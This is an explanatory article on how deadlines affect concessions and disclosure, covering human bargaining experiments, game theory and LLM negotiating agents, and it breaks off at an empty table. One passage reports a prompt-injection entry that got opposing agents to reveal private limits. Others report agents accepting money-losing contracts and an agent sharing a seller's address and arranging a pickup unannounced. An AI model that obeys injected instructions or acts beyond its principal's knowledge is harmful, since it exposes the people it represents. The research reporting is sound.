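# Time pressure and the timing of concessions and disclosures by AI bargaining agents

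## Limits, offers and deadlines in bargaining

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. Each wants better terms for itself, and neither knows the worst terms the other would accept. Time matters because an offer may lapse, a shop may close, or one party may be unable to wait. Researchers have studied how people bargain against deadlines since at least the 1980s. More recently, software agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, have begun to bargain too, each on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal.

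Some AI agents already bargain with real money. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate payment terms and price discounts with its suppliers (Procurement Magazine, July 2026). *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists Maersk and Vodafone among the other firms whose AI negotiators agree binding terms. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers that the company said can "negotiate on their behalf" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Within weeks, Muse had agreed a price with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, passed on the seller's address and arranged a pickup before the seller realised that anyone was coming (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*).

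### A buyer, a seller and ten rounds

Suppose a buyer and a seller are haggling over a used bicycle. The buyer would pay at most 160 dollars and opens with an offer of 80. The seller would take no less than 100 and opens by asking for 200. They have ten rounds, and each may make one offer per round. If the tenth round ends without agreement, the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money.

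The buyer's 160 and the seller's 100 are their reservation values, or limits, the worst terms each will accept. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal would. The gap between the limits, here 60, is the surplus, and the price determines how the two parties divide it. At 130 each gains 30. At 145 the seller gains 45 and the buyer 15, so the seller's surplus share is 75% and the buyer's 25%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives the shares, which always add up to one, as (b − p)/(b − s) for the buyer and (p − s)/(b − s) for the seller, where b is the buyer's limit, s is the seller's limit and p is the price.

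Both opening offers lie well outside the range in which a deal is possible, which leaves each side room to concede. A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards the other side. A buyer who goes from 80 to 100 has conceded 20. Bergemann and colleagues measure a concession against the room the party had left. The buyer's offer of 80 was 80 below the buyer's limit, so conceding 20 used up a quarter of that room. Many bargaining programs follow a concession schedule, a rule that sets each offer according to how much of the available time has passed.

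Limits often come from the outside option, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. If a shop down the road sells the same bicycle for 140, the buyer has no reason to pay more than 140 here, and the surplus shrinks from 60 to 40. Experimenters often remove this complication. Liang and Xu (2026) set both outside options to zero in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of supply contracts, so that the credibility of a threat to walk away would not affect the results.

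The seller who is offered 80 cannot tell whether the buyer would go up to 160 or stop at 90. If the buyer's limit were 90, it would be below the seller's, so no price would suit both and the right outcome would be no deal. Bergemann and colleagues built this uncertainty into their experiments by setting the buyer's limit below the seller's in a third of the 600 listings over which their models bargained.

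When limits are private, some mutually beneficial deals fail even if both parties bargain well. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under broad conditions, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a trade whenever a surplus exists, unless an outsider subsidises it. This is because the parties have an incentive to bluff. A seller with a limit of 100 does better, if believed, by behaving like a seller with a limit of 140, but the bluff sometimes prevents a deal that would have benefited both parties. A single missed deal is therefore weak evidence that somebody bargained badly.

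### Taking turns

In alternating offers, the buyer and seller take turns proposing a price. For example, the buyer proposes 80, the seller accepts or counters with 200, and the buyer then accepts or makes a new offer. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is the classic treatment, and the experiments of Bergemann and colleagues and of Liang and Xu both follow this pattern. Who makes the last offer can matter a good deal. If the seller makes the last offer of the tenth round and asks for 155, the buyer can only accept a gain of 5 or leave with nothing.

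In simultaneous offers, each party names a price without seeing the other's, so neither can wait for the other to move first within a round. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this form in 1983. If the buyer names 140 and the seller 120, they trade at a price in between, which is 130 if they split the difference. If the buyer names 80 and the seller 200, there is no trade, though a repeated version lets them try again.

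Studies also count rounds differently, which makes their deadlines hard to compare. Liang and Xu count every offer as a round, so their ten-round limit allows each side five offers, half as many as the bicycle's buyer and seller each have.

### Rounds, seconds and the cost of waiting

A round limit caps the number of messages or offers, and if the parties haven't agreed by the last one, there is no deal. For example, if the buyer and seller of a bicycle are limited to ten offers each, they can take a minute or a week over their ninth offers and still have a tenth. Both can count how many offers remain.

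A clock limit is a deadline in seconds or minutes, and it passes whether or not anyone speaks. How many offers fit inside it depends on how long each one takes. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) deducted time for each message at a speaking pace of 150 words a minute. At that pace a 90-word message takes 36 seconds, so a six-minute limit allows ten messages, or five rounds of the bicycle negotiation. Messages half as long would let the pair complete all ten rounds. Under a clock limit, an agent that argues at length therefore makes fewer offers, and it can lose a deal even when an acceptable price has been offered.

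A cost of delay means that a deal loses value while the parties talk, even if they have no deadline. A crate of strawberries, for example, spoils as they bargain over it. Economists usually express this loss with a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains if the parties reach it one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the surplus of 60 is worth 54 in the second round and 48.6 in the third.

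A cost of delay penalizes waiting from the start, while a round or clock limit imposes no penalty until it is reached. Holding out against a limit therefore seems harmless for most of the negotiation, and among people, agreements tend to cluster just before the end (the deadline effect). Some experiments combine these pressures. Liang and Xu gave their agents both a ten-round cap and discount factors, so either could have contributed to an early deal in that setting. They also ran a version without discounting.

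### How an LLM agent bargains

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To turn one into a bargaining agent, a developer first writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before anything else. The prompt for the bicycle's buyer would describe the item and the task, give the limit of 160, and explain that a lower price is better. A prompt may also contain advice, such as the advice in Bergemann and colleagues' prompts to open aggressively, pace concessions and walk away when appropriate.

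The principal may have no further say after that. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experimental marketplace in which the company's Claude models traded employees' belongings, no human intervened once trading began. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with a budget of 100 dollars. Claude interviewed them beforehand about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their target prices and their agent's negotiating style. The agent has to guess anything its principal forgets to mention in such an interview.

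On each turn the agent typically produces a message in ordinary language and a structured offer, which is a price or a set of terms in a fixed format that software can read. The offer is separate because a message can be ambiguous. If an agent writes "I could perhaps see 130", the counterparty (the other side in the negotiation) may take this as an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore let their agents make binding offers only through a dedicated command. Other commands allowed an agent to accept or reject an offer, send a message, look up past prices or quit, with at most three commands per turn. Before acting, the agent could also write its reasoning in a text block that the counterparty never saw.

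Sehgal and colleagues used a similar format for a more complex negotiation, in which a hiring manager and a job candidate bargained over issues such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date. Each turn contained a message, a proposed contract, and two yes-or-no fields, one for accepting the other side's last proposal and one for taking the outside option. Even with a fixed format, Liang and Xu found four deals in which GPT-4o-mini had entered a price per unit in the field for the total payment.

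The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the software around it stores the conversation and sends back the instructions and every message and offer so far each time. Sehgal and colleagues did this on every turn, which was easy because their negotiations averaged only 471 words. In round seven, the buyer's agent can take account of its bid in round four only because that bid is in the record. If a developer cuts old messages to save space, which is called memory truncation, the agent has to bargain without a record of the concessions it made in them.

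This way of working also makes rounds much easier for an agent to follow than seconds. The model has no clock, so it can count the messages in the record but can't tell how long they took unless somebody adds the times. Sehgal and colleagues told some agents the total time once, at the start, and gave others a running countdown, with a note such as "137 seconds left" before each message from the other side. An LLM's loss from delay is also artificial. As Liang and Xu point out, a round between two models takes seconds, so the discount factor in their experiments was a number in the prompt and need not match what the principal loses by waiting.

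The limit is also only a line of text, and a model can break it. Liang and Xu instructed all their agents to reject contracts that would lose them money. The weakest group they tested (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) still accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max). Their paper dates from July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Outright breaches of the limit no longer look like the main worry for capable models in simple settings, because an agent can obey its instructions and still bargain badly. A buyer's agent that pays 155 dollars for the bicycle stays within its limit but gives away 55 of the 60 dollars.

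### Stated and inferred disclosure

A seller who knew that the buyer's limit was 160 could hold out for something like 155. There are two ways to find out.

Stated disclosure means telling the other side, in words, one's reservation value, deadline or weak position, for example "160 is the most I can pay" or "I need the bicycle by tonight". An LLM agent is vulnerable here because its secret limit and the counterparty's messages are in the same text, all of which the model reads before it answers. The counterparty can exploit this with prompt injection, planting instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will follow them. An entry called "Inject+Voss" did so in a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. It got opposing agents to reveal their private positions and finished among the high performers, according to PYMNTS.

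Inferred disclosure is information about a limit that the other side can work out from offers and timing. Suppose the buyer bids 80, 120, 140, 150 and 155. Each step is half the one before, so a seller who extends the pattern can infer a limit of 160 without asking. The inference may be wrong, because a buyer can shrink the steps on purpose to make a false limit look real. Bergemann and colleagues advised their agents to taper their concessions to signal their limits. The timing of an acceptance also reveals information. A buyer who accepts 150 in the second round shows that the limit is at least 150 and that they had little interest in testing the seller further.

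A principal can forbid the first kind of leak, though how well this works depends on the model. The second is harder to prevent, because an agent cannot bargain without making offers, and every offer reveals some information. Disclosure is sometimes better than silence. Liang and Xu cite experiments with people, by Andrew Davis and Kyle Hyndman (2025), in which voluntary disclosure helped the parties overcome frictions in finding a match. The harm a disclosure does depends on when it comes and how the counterparty uses it. The questions are therefore when LLM agents concede as the rounds or seconds run down, what they reveal by conceding, and who ends up with the 60 dollars.

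## Why people settle near the deadline

People who bargain against a deadline often settle just before it, even when they could have made the same deal much earlier. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker described this pattern in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), and others have since offered several explanations. In some, bargainers plan ahead for the last moment, while in others habit or stress is enough to produce the delay. An AI agent might be subject to only some of these causes, so it matters which ones produce the effect in people.

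### Deals in the last seconds

Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker studied pairs of people who had to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ. If one person's prize is $20 and the other's is $5, an even split gives both the same chance of winning, while giving 20 tickets to the first person and 80 to the second gives both the same average winnings, $4. Each person can therefore defend a different split as fair. The pairs had only minutes to exchange messages and proposals by computer. There was no penalty for agreeing late, but if time ran out without an agreement, neither person got any tickets.

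The experiments differed in the size of the prizes and in what each person knew about the other's prize, and these differences affected the terms of the deals. People who knew only their own prize tended to split the tickets evenly, while those who knew both prizes often moved towards equal winnings. The timing changed much less, and a large share of deals came in the last seconds whatever the prizes were. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, call the concentration of agreements near the end "far more robust" than other aspects of the outcome. If people settled late only because a particular dispute was hard to resolve, the timing would probably vary more with the dispute.

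A shorter deadline has little effect on what people ask for but a large effect on whether they agree. Emin Karagözoğlu and Martin Kocher tested this with 360 students at a Turkish university (*Bargaining under Time Pressure from Deadlines*, 2019). Each pair of students played two department heads dividing a salary budget. A general-knowledge quiz decided which of them was the high performer. According to the instructions, management had previously given the high performer two-thirds of the budget, but the total had since changed, so the high performer could appeal to precedent and the low performer to equality. They could send proposals and messages at any time until one of them accepted, and both earned nothing if neither accepted before the deadline. Of the 180 pairs, 89 had ten minutes, 70 had 90 seconds and 21 had 45 seconds.

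High performers opened by asking for 69% of the budget on average, and low performers opened by offering them 50%. The gap between these openings and the amount people conceded between their first proposal and the final deal were both about the same with 90 seconds as with ten minutes. High performers received 59% on average in the ten-minute deals and 60% in the 90-second deals. The concession figures cover only the pairs that agreed, so they leave out the people who may have conceded least.

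Only 4.5% of the ten-minute pairs ended without a deal, compared with 31.4% of the 90-second pairs and 38.1% of the small 45-second group. The 90-second pairs did have time to bargain, and exchanged 5.2 proposals on average, compared with 11.5 for the ten-minute pairs. Karagözoğlu and Kocher think the two rival ideas of fairness caused the failures. People with less time started just as far apart and did not concede any more readily, so more of them were still deadlocked at the end. Each student bargained only once, and the researchers suspect that practice would reduce failures.

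Time pressure also made equal splits less likely among the pairs that did agree, but it did not reliably make the two-thirds split favoured by precedent more common. Karagözoğlu and Kocher tentatively suggest that people with little time to think may rely on whatever reference point is most prominent in the instructions.

The shorter deadline did not clearly make last-moment deals more common. Among the pairs that reached agreement, 24 of 48 (50%) did so in the last five seconds when they had 90 seconds, compared with 26 of 85 (31%) when they had ten minutes. But these percentages leave out the pairs that never agreed, and there were far more of those in the 90-second group. When they are included, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

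| What happened | Ten minutes (89 pairs) | 90 seconds (70 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with more than five seconds left | 59 (66%) | 24 (34%) |
| Deal in the last five seconds | 26 (29%) | 24 (34%) |
| No deal | 4 (4.5%) | 22 (31%) |

About the same share of pairs in each group made a deal at the last moment. The shorter deadline mainly replaced earlier deals with failures. Leaving out the failures shrinks the 90-second group, so last-moment deals make up a larger share of it. Comparing deadlines for AI agents using only completed deals can mislead in the same way.

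The ten-minute group is the better evidence that people wait even when they don't need to. Nearly a third of its deals came in the last five seconds, which is less than 1% of the time available. Some of this lateness reflects how far apart people began. Pairs with a larger gap between their first proposals were more likely to settle in the last five seconds, possibly because they needed more time to reach agreement.

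Other experiments give a more favourable picture of time pressure. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* is a 1998 meta-analysis by Alice Stuhlmacher, Treena Gillespie and Matthew Champagne. According to Karagözoğlu and Kocher, most of the studies it covered found that people conceded and cooperated more when time was short, though the effect depended on the incentives and the number of issues. Federica Alberti, Werner Güth and colleagues likewise found in 2017 that people with a longer horizon conceded less and failed to agree more often. A shorter deadline gives people less room to hold out, but also less time to recover if they hold out too long. Whether it helps them agree therefore seems to depend on the dispute.

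### Strikes and trials

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz cite 5,002 labour contract negotiations in the United States, 31% of which ended in agreement at the deadline. They also cite Gerald Williams's 1983 figures for civil lawsuits in Arizona, 70% of which settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

These records show that late deals are common when the stakes are high and the negotiators are professionals, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. As a trial approaches, lawyers learn more about the evidence and face the cost of preparing for court, and either could prompt a settlement even if neither side was waiting as a tactic. The expiry of a labour contract is also a less strict deadline than the end of the tenth round in the bicycle negotiation, because a union and an employer can keep talking during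 a strike or while work continues under the old terms. Attempts to explain the effect therefore rely on laboratory experiments, which remove most of these complications.

### The power of the last offer

The simplest explanation is that the last person to make an offer has an advantage. Take the bicycle again, and suppose the buyer would pay up to 160 dollars, the seller would accept as little as 100, and each knows the other's limit. The negotiation has two rounds. In the first, the buyer makes an offer, which the seller accepts or refuses. If the seller refuses, the seller names a price in the second round, and the negotiation ends whether or not the buyer accepts it. Prices are in whole dollars, and neither side loses anything by waiting.

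We can solve this by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. In the second round the seller can ask for 159 dollars. The buyer gains 1 dollar by accepting and nothing by refusing, so a buyer who cares only about money accepts. The seller therefore expects to gain 59 dollars in the second round and has no reason to take less in the first. If the buyer offers 130, which would split the surplus evenly, the seller refuses and asks for 159. Whether the buyer offers 159 immediately or pays it a round later, the seller gets 59 of the 60 dollars. If the seller made the first offer and the buyer the last, the price would be 101.

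The example explains who gains, but not why anyone would wait. When both sides know each other's limits and take turns in a fixed order, they can foresee the result and might as well agree at once. They also agree at once in Rubinstein's bargaining model, where delay makes a deal worth less to both sides. Waiting becomes useful when either side may speak at any time, because each would like to make the offer that leaves the other no time to reply.

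In 1993, Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove modeled a version of this contest in which offers take an unpredictable time to reach the other side, so a party that waits too long may miss the deadline. The parties hold back early, make serious offers late, and sometimes fail to reach a deal. Both the late deals and the failures happen because each side risks missing the deadline in order to make the final offer.

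People don't press this advantage nearly as far as they could in theory. The standard test is the ultimatum game, which Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. By backward induction, the proposer should offer the smallest possible amount and the responder should accept it. In practice, responders receive much closer to half, partly because they turn down offers that seem unfair. The game is a poor way to study deadlines because the proposer already has the last offer, so adding a deadline doesn't change the prediction.

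### A game in which the deadline reverses the prediction

Gneezy and colleagues designed a game without this drawback, the reverse ultimatum game. A proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens, each worth 5 cents. The proposer offers the responder some number of tokens. If the responder rejects the offer, the proposer can either make another that is at least one token higher or stop the game, in which case neither gets anything. Both must receive at least one token in any deal, so the highest possible offer is 24.

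In theory, the responder should get 24 tokens when there is no deadline. If the responder has just rejected 23, the proposer can stop and get nothing, or offer 24 and keep one. One token is better than none, so the proposer raises the offer. The same is true after the responder rejects any lower offer. The proposer may threaten to stop, but a proposer who cares only about tokens would never follow through, and a responder who understands this keeps refusing until the offer reaches 24.

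A deadline reverses the prediction. The proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token. There is no time for a better offer, so the responder must choose between one token and none. The deadline alone should therefore raise the proposer's share from one token to 24.

The researchers had 96 people each play one version of this game 25 times, changing pairs after every game. Some groups had no deadline, some had three minutes and some had one minute. Everyone saw a clock, including the groups with no deadline.

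The deadline moved the division in the predicted direction, but not very far. On average, responders who reached a deal received 13.34 tokens without a deadline, 11.48 with three minutes and 10.52 with one minute, which is still far more than one token. The proposers without a deadline were less forgiving than assumed in the theory, and walked away in 38 of their 300 games. A responder could almost always reject 12 tokens safely, but after a rejection of 13 the proposer ended the game about a fifth of the time. A responder offered 13 would therefore have done better on average to accept than to hold out for 14, and 13 was the most common deal.

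The effect on timing was clearer. Without a deadline, 42% of the deals came in the first 40 seconds. With a three-minute deadline, only 15.3% came that early, and 75.6% came in the last 20 seconds. With a one-minute deadline, 87.5% came in the last ten seconds. On average, the last proposal came about a minute later in the three-minute games than in the games with no deadline, so people who had less time took longer to agree. A need for extra time does not easily explain this. Proposers caused most of the delay, since responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final proposal.

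The proposers' tactic also led to more failed games. Judging by the number of deals, about 13% of games with no deadline ended without agreement, compared with about 20% of three-minute games and 22% of one-minute games. Counting failed games as zero, proposers averaged 10.2 tokens per game with no deadline and 11.3 with one minute, while responders' average fell from 11.7 to 8.2. The deadline helped the side that could use it, but responders lost about three times as much as proposers gained, and the difference was lost in failed games.

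Another 63 people played a version with two responders, in which a proposer who gave up on the first could turn to the second. Competition lowered the responder's average share of a deal to 10.60 tokens with no deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute deadline. People seemed to learn in these games. Deals with a deadline came later as the session went on, and responders accepted an average of only 7.07 tokens in the last five games. The average shares showed no such trend in the one-responder games.

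Other experiments show that how late people settle depends on what they gain by waiting. In *Deadline Effects in Ultimatum Bargaining*, a 2001 working paper, Güth, Vittoria Levati and Boris Maciejovsky let a proposer make and repeat a demand over several periods. In one version the sum to be divided stayed the same, and according to Gneezy and colleagues the extra periods made little difference to how people divided it, as one would expect if the proposer has the last offer anyway. In *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining*, published in 2005, the same three economists tested how well the deadline effect holds up when the sum shrinks or the bargainers take turns as proposer. Both changes led to earlier deals, since waiting is much less attractive when it costs money or gives someone else the next chance to propose.

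### When the limits are private

In the last-offer explanation, both sides know how much there is to divide. In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (2013), Fuchs and Skrzypacz showed that deals can also cluster at a deadline because one side doesn't know the other's limit. In their model, a seller makes all the offers and can change the price as often as they like. The buyer knows the seller's limit, but the seller doesn't know the buyer's. Both lose by waiting.

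Suppose the bicycle's seller would accept as little as 100 dollars and believes the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200. A deal at the deadline is worth 90% of what the same deal is worth at the start, and neither side gains anything without a deal.

At the deadline, the seller can make an offer that is truly final. If no buyer has bought yet, the best price is $150. Half of the possible buyers would accept it, so the seller gains $50 half of the time, or $25 on average. Asking for $160 would bring in more per sale but fewer sales, and asking for $140 would do the opposite. Either price would lower the average gain to $24.

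Before the deadline, the seller can't make such a threat. Suppose the seller opens at 180. A buyer with a limit of 190 could accept and gain 10, but knows that if they refuse, the seller will conclude the price was too high and soon ask for less. So the buyer refuses. If there were no deadline, and the seller could revise the price very quickly, this problem would drive the price towards 100 almost at once. Ronald Coase made this argument about monopolists in 1972.

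The deadline keeps the opening price from falling further, because the seller would rather wait for the final offer than sell for much less now. In this example, the final price of 150 would give the seller a gain of 50 dollars, which is worth 45 after a 10% reduction for the wait, so the opening price settles at 145. A buyer with a limit of 200 accepts and gains 55 dollars now, because waiting for a slightly better price would mean losing a tenth of a large gain. A buyer with a limit of 160 would gain only 15 dollars, so that buyer has little to lose from a delay and waits.

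As the buyers with the highest limits buy and leave, the seller learns that the remaining ones would pay less, and gradually lowers the price to about 140. By then only the buyers with limits above 180, about 20% of the possible buyers, have bought. Those with limits between 140 and 180, another 40%, accept the final offer of 140. The other 40% go without a bicycle, although each would have paid more than the seller's limit. About two-thirds of the deals therefore happen at the deadline, without anyone making a mistake or panicking.

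In this example, the fraction of possible buyers still bargaining just before the deadline is exp(−2(1/d − 1)), where d is the share of a deal's value that remains at the deadline. Half of these buyers then accept the last offer. When d is 0.9, the fraction is about 0.80. When d is 0.6, it drops to 0.26, and only about 15% of all deals come at the deadline. If waiting removes almost none of a deal's value, nearly all buyers wait.

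Fuchs and Skrzypacz also considered what happens if the parties keep something after the deadline, such as a chance to trade later. They predict that the worse the consequences of failing to agree, the more deals there will be overall, and the larger the share of those deals made at the deadline. A deadline that ends the opportunity to trade, as in an experiment where both sides get nothing after the last round, is harsher than one that only ends a meeting.

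### Pretending to be stubborn

A bargainer may also hold out to look like someone who will never give way. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) assumes that some people may really be this obstinate. Suppose a few buyers will never pay more than 110 for the bicycle. A buyer who would pay 160 has a reason to copy them. If the seller comes to believe that this buyer won't go above 110 either, the seller's best choice is to take 110.

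The seller can bluff in the same way at 150, and then neither side wants to concede first, because conceding reveals the bluff and gives the other side the better terms. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give up. When the parties are unsure exactly when the deadline will arrive, this becomes brinkmanship, because each lets the risk of losing the deal grow to put pressure on the other. Fanning shows that rational people who bargain this way can produce a rush of deals before a deadline.

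Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann proposed a related explanation in 1993. In their model, anyone who turns down an offer is committed never to accept a worse one. A seller who has refused 120 can't later settle for 115, so negotiators can raise their own minimum by refusing an offer. Gneezy and colleagues note that this too leads negotiators to delay until the deadline. The commitment could come from pride, or from having to explain the final price to a boss who knows about the earlier offer.

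### Foresight, habit and stress

These theories all require foresight, but in different amounts. To use the last offer, a bargainer only has to see one step ahead, that the other side won't have time to answer. The buyer in Fuchs and Skrzypacz's model has to predict how the seller will change the price after each refusal. Fanning's bargainers have to track what the other side believes about them and how that belief changes as time passes without a concession.

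Habit alone could also produce late deals. Some people hold their position for most of the time available and give way at the end because they think that is how bargaining is done, or because it has worked before. Two people who do this will settle late even in a game where waiting gives neither an advantage. People with a different habit, such as meeting halfway as soon as both have made an offer, will settle early even when they could gain by waiting. Neither habit requires them to work out who will speak last.

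Stress may also lead people to settle near the deadline. A person watching the seconds run out may accept terms that they would have refused a minute earlier. But pressure can also make people less willing to agree. In a 2003 ultimatum game study by Matthias Sutter and colleagues, responders rejected about 60% of offers under time pressure, compared with 20% when they had plenty of time. The difference disappeared when people played repeatedly, so it may have been a reaction to an unfamiliar situation. In 2011, Dominique Cappelletti and colleagues studied proposers instead. Proposers offered slightly more under time pressure, but the increase was clear only when the stakes were high, and a distracting mental task had no systematic effect on offers. If stress alone caused the rush of deals, one would expect these results to point more consistently towards agreement.

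The strongest evidence for foresight comes from cases in which the value of waiting changes but people can still see the clock. In the reverse ultimatum game, proposers waited when a deadline gave them the last word and often settled quickly when it did not. Roth and Axel Ockenfels found something similar in online auctions in 2002. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon, which also ran auctions then, extended them whenever somebody bid near the end. More than two-thirds of the eBay auctions in their sample received a bid in the last hour, compared with fewer than a quarter of Amazon's. Experienced bidders were more likely than beginners to bid late on eBay and less likely to do so on Amazon, apparently because they had learned when bidding late was useful. An auction is not a two-person negotiation, but the comparison separates the effect of a deadline that rewards the last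 move from that of one that doesn't.

People's foresight is limited. Some proposers in the reverse ultimatum game made serious offers long before the deadline, and some responders accepted them, although in theory neither should have. The students in Karagözoğlu and Kocher's experiment made much the same opening demands with 90 seconds as with ten minutes, and many then failed to agree. Someone who had thought the negotiation through would probably have opened closer to a deal or conceded sooner. The human deadline effect seems to come from a mixture of partial foresight and rules of thumb, and stress seems to add some failures to agree.

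For an LLM agent, the same causes would have different strengths. Stress is the least likely to carry over, since a model has no bodily stress response and no plans after the negotiation, though it may imitate how people write when they are in a hurry. Habit is more plausible because models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of haggling advice and many accounts of last-minute deals, though they could equally have learned to compromise early. The effect of foresight depends on whether the model works out the consequences of the last round and applies them to its current offer.

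A cluster of late deals between two AI agents would therefore not be enough to show that they were planning ahead. The lack of one would not show that they couldn't, because good planners might agree in the first round if the limits are known and the order of turns is fixed. A more useful test is to change only who makes the last offer. An agent with foresight should hold out when it makes the last offer and accept less when its counterparty does, whereas an agent following a habit should make much the same concessions either way.

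## How AI agents spread their concessions over the rounds

Many bargaining programs built before LLMs followed a fixed formula for how fast to concede. An LLM agent has no formula unless a developer puts one in its prompt, so researchers have to infer its pace from its offers. The formulas are still the easiest place to start, because we can use them to calculate how a change of pace affects a deal.

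### Conceding by formula

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, described programs that bargain with each other over the price, quality and timing of a service. Their example was British Telecom's process for quoting a customer the cost of a new network, in which several departments and outside firms had to agree terms, sometimes by a hard deadline. In simplified form, their main rule is:

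offer = opening + (limit − opening) × (t/T)^α

Here t is the number of rounds that have passed, T is the total number of rounds, and α sets the shape of the schedule. The agent makes its opening offer at the start, when t/T is 0, and offers its limit at the deadline, when t/T is 1. If α is 1, the agent concedes the same amount every round. If α is above 1, it concedes late, and if α is below 1, it concedes early.

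The bicycle buyer opens at 80 dollars and has a limit of 160. At round 5 of 10, half the time has passed. With α = 1, the buyer has conceded half of the 80 dollars between its opening offer and its limit, so it offers 120. With α = 3, it has conceded only an eighth and offers 90. With α = 1/3, it has conceded 79% and offers about 143.

If the seller follows the same rule, going down from 200 towards 100, the two can trade once their offers cross. If they share the same α, then in every round both have used up the same fraction, x, of their room. The offers cross when 80 + 80x = 200 − 100x, so x is two-thirds and the price is about 133. α determines only how long it takes to reach that price.

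| Buyer's α | Seller's α | Offers cross at about round | Price at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 133 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 133 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 133 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 7 | 110 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 8 | 153 |

The timing of concessions therefore affects when the deal is reached if both agents follow the same schedule, and the price if their schedules differ. A buyer who concedes late against a seller who concedes early pays about $110 and gets $50 of the $60 surplus. If the buyer concedes early and the seller late, the buyer gets less than $7.

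This gives each side a reason to concede later than the other. If both do so and neither loses anything by waiting, their offers cross closer and closer to the deadline. So two programs could produce a deadline effect just because their designers chose a high α.

The opening offers also affect the price and the round in which the offers cross. The price in the first three rows is 133 rather than 130 because the seller started 100 dollars from their limit and the buyer only 80. If the seller had opened at 300, the offers would cross at about 143, and with α = 1 this would happen in round 8 instead of round 7.

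Faratin and colleagues wrote the exponent as 1/β and called the late conceders "Boulware", after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one firm offer. They called the early ones "Conceders". Each of their agents accepts an offer once it is better for that agent than the one it is about to make. With α = 1, for example, the bicycle's buyer offers 136 in round 7, and the seller accepts because it was about to ask for 130.

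The same agents could also respond to things other than time. An imitative tactic copies the size of the other side's last concession, and an agent can take a weighted average of the offers that several tactics produce. Suppose the seller's schedule would lower its offer from 140 to 130 dollars, but the buyer has just conceded 8 dollars, so imitation would lower it to 132. If the seller gives the schedule three times as much weight as imitation, its next offer is 130.50. The weights can change during a negotiation, so an agent can start by imitating and rely more on the schedule as the deadline approaches.

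Some bargaining programs still follow explicit concession schedules. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, 2026) tested nine kinds of bargaining program in a simulated freight market, where each shipper and carrier had six turns to agree on a price. The simplest program opened at a fixed distance from its target and then made concessions that shrank by a constant ratio. On its last turn, it accepted any offer within its limit.

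Nine LLMs, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, also bargained in this market. The researchers compared them with the two strongest programs, one that calculated the expected value of each possible offer and one that had learned by imitation. The LLMs lost 32 of the 36 comparisons, and the other four were too close to call. These were open models running on a single workstation, so the result doesn't show how a leading model of late 2026 would do.

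### People and small models haggling over a house

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the pace at which LLMs and people make concessions by fitting curves to their offers. The negotiations were over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller could accept no less than $225,000, so a price of $230,000 would split the surplus evenly. The human offers came from a 2023 experiment by Mourad Heddaya and colleagues. Four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) each bargained against a copy of itself 100 times.

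With the formula above, an agent can speed up or slow down, but it can't hold firm, give way quickly and then hold firm again. Shah and colleagues wanted a curve that could do this, and chose the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1:

offer = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the round, d is the middle of the agent's range of offers, b is half the width of that range, a is the pace, and c determines when the offers move fastest. A bicycle buyer with d = 120, b = 40, a = 1 and c = 5 offers about 81 in round 3, 90 in round 4, 120 in round 5, 150 in round 6 and 159 in round 7, so nearly all of the movement comes in the middle rounds.

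Two measures summarise the curve. Burstiness is the pace multiplied by the span, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations. It is high when an agent makes a large move quickly. The Concession-Rigidity Index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds and 1.32/|a| is roughly the length of the fast phase in rounds. The buyer just described has a fast phase of 1.32 rounds out of 10, so its index is 0.87. An agent that concedes steadily throughout has an index near 0.

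The table gives the median results when the two sides could talk freely, with the average number of turns.

| | Buyer's burstiness | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's burstiness | Seller's rigidity | Turns | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
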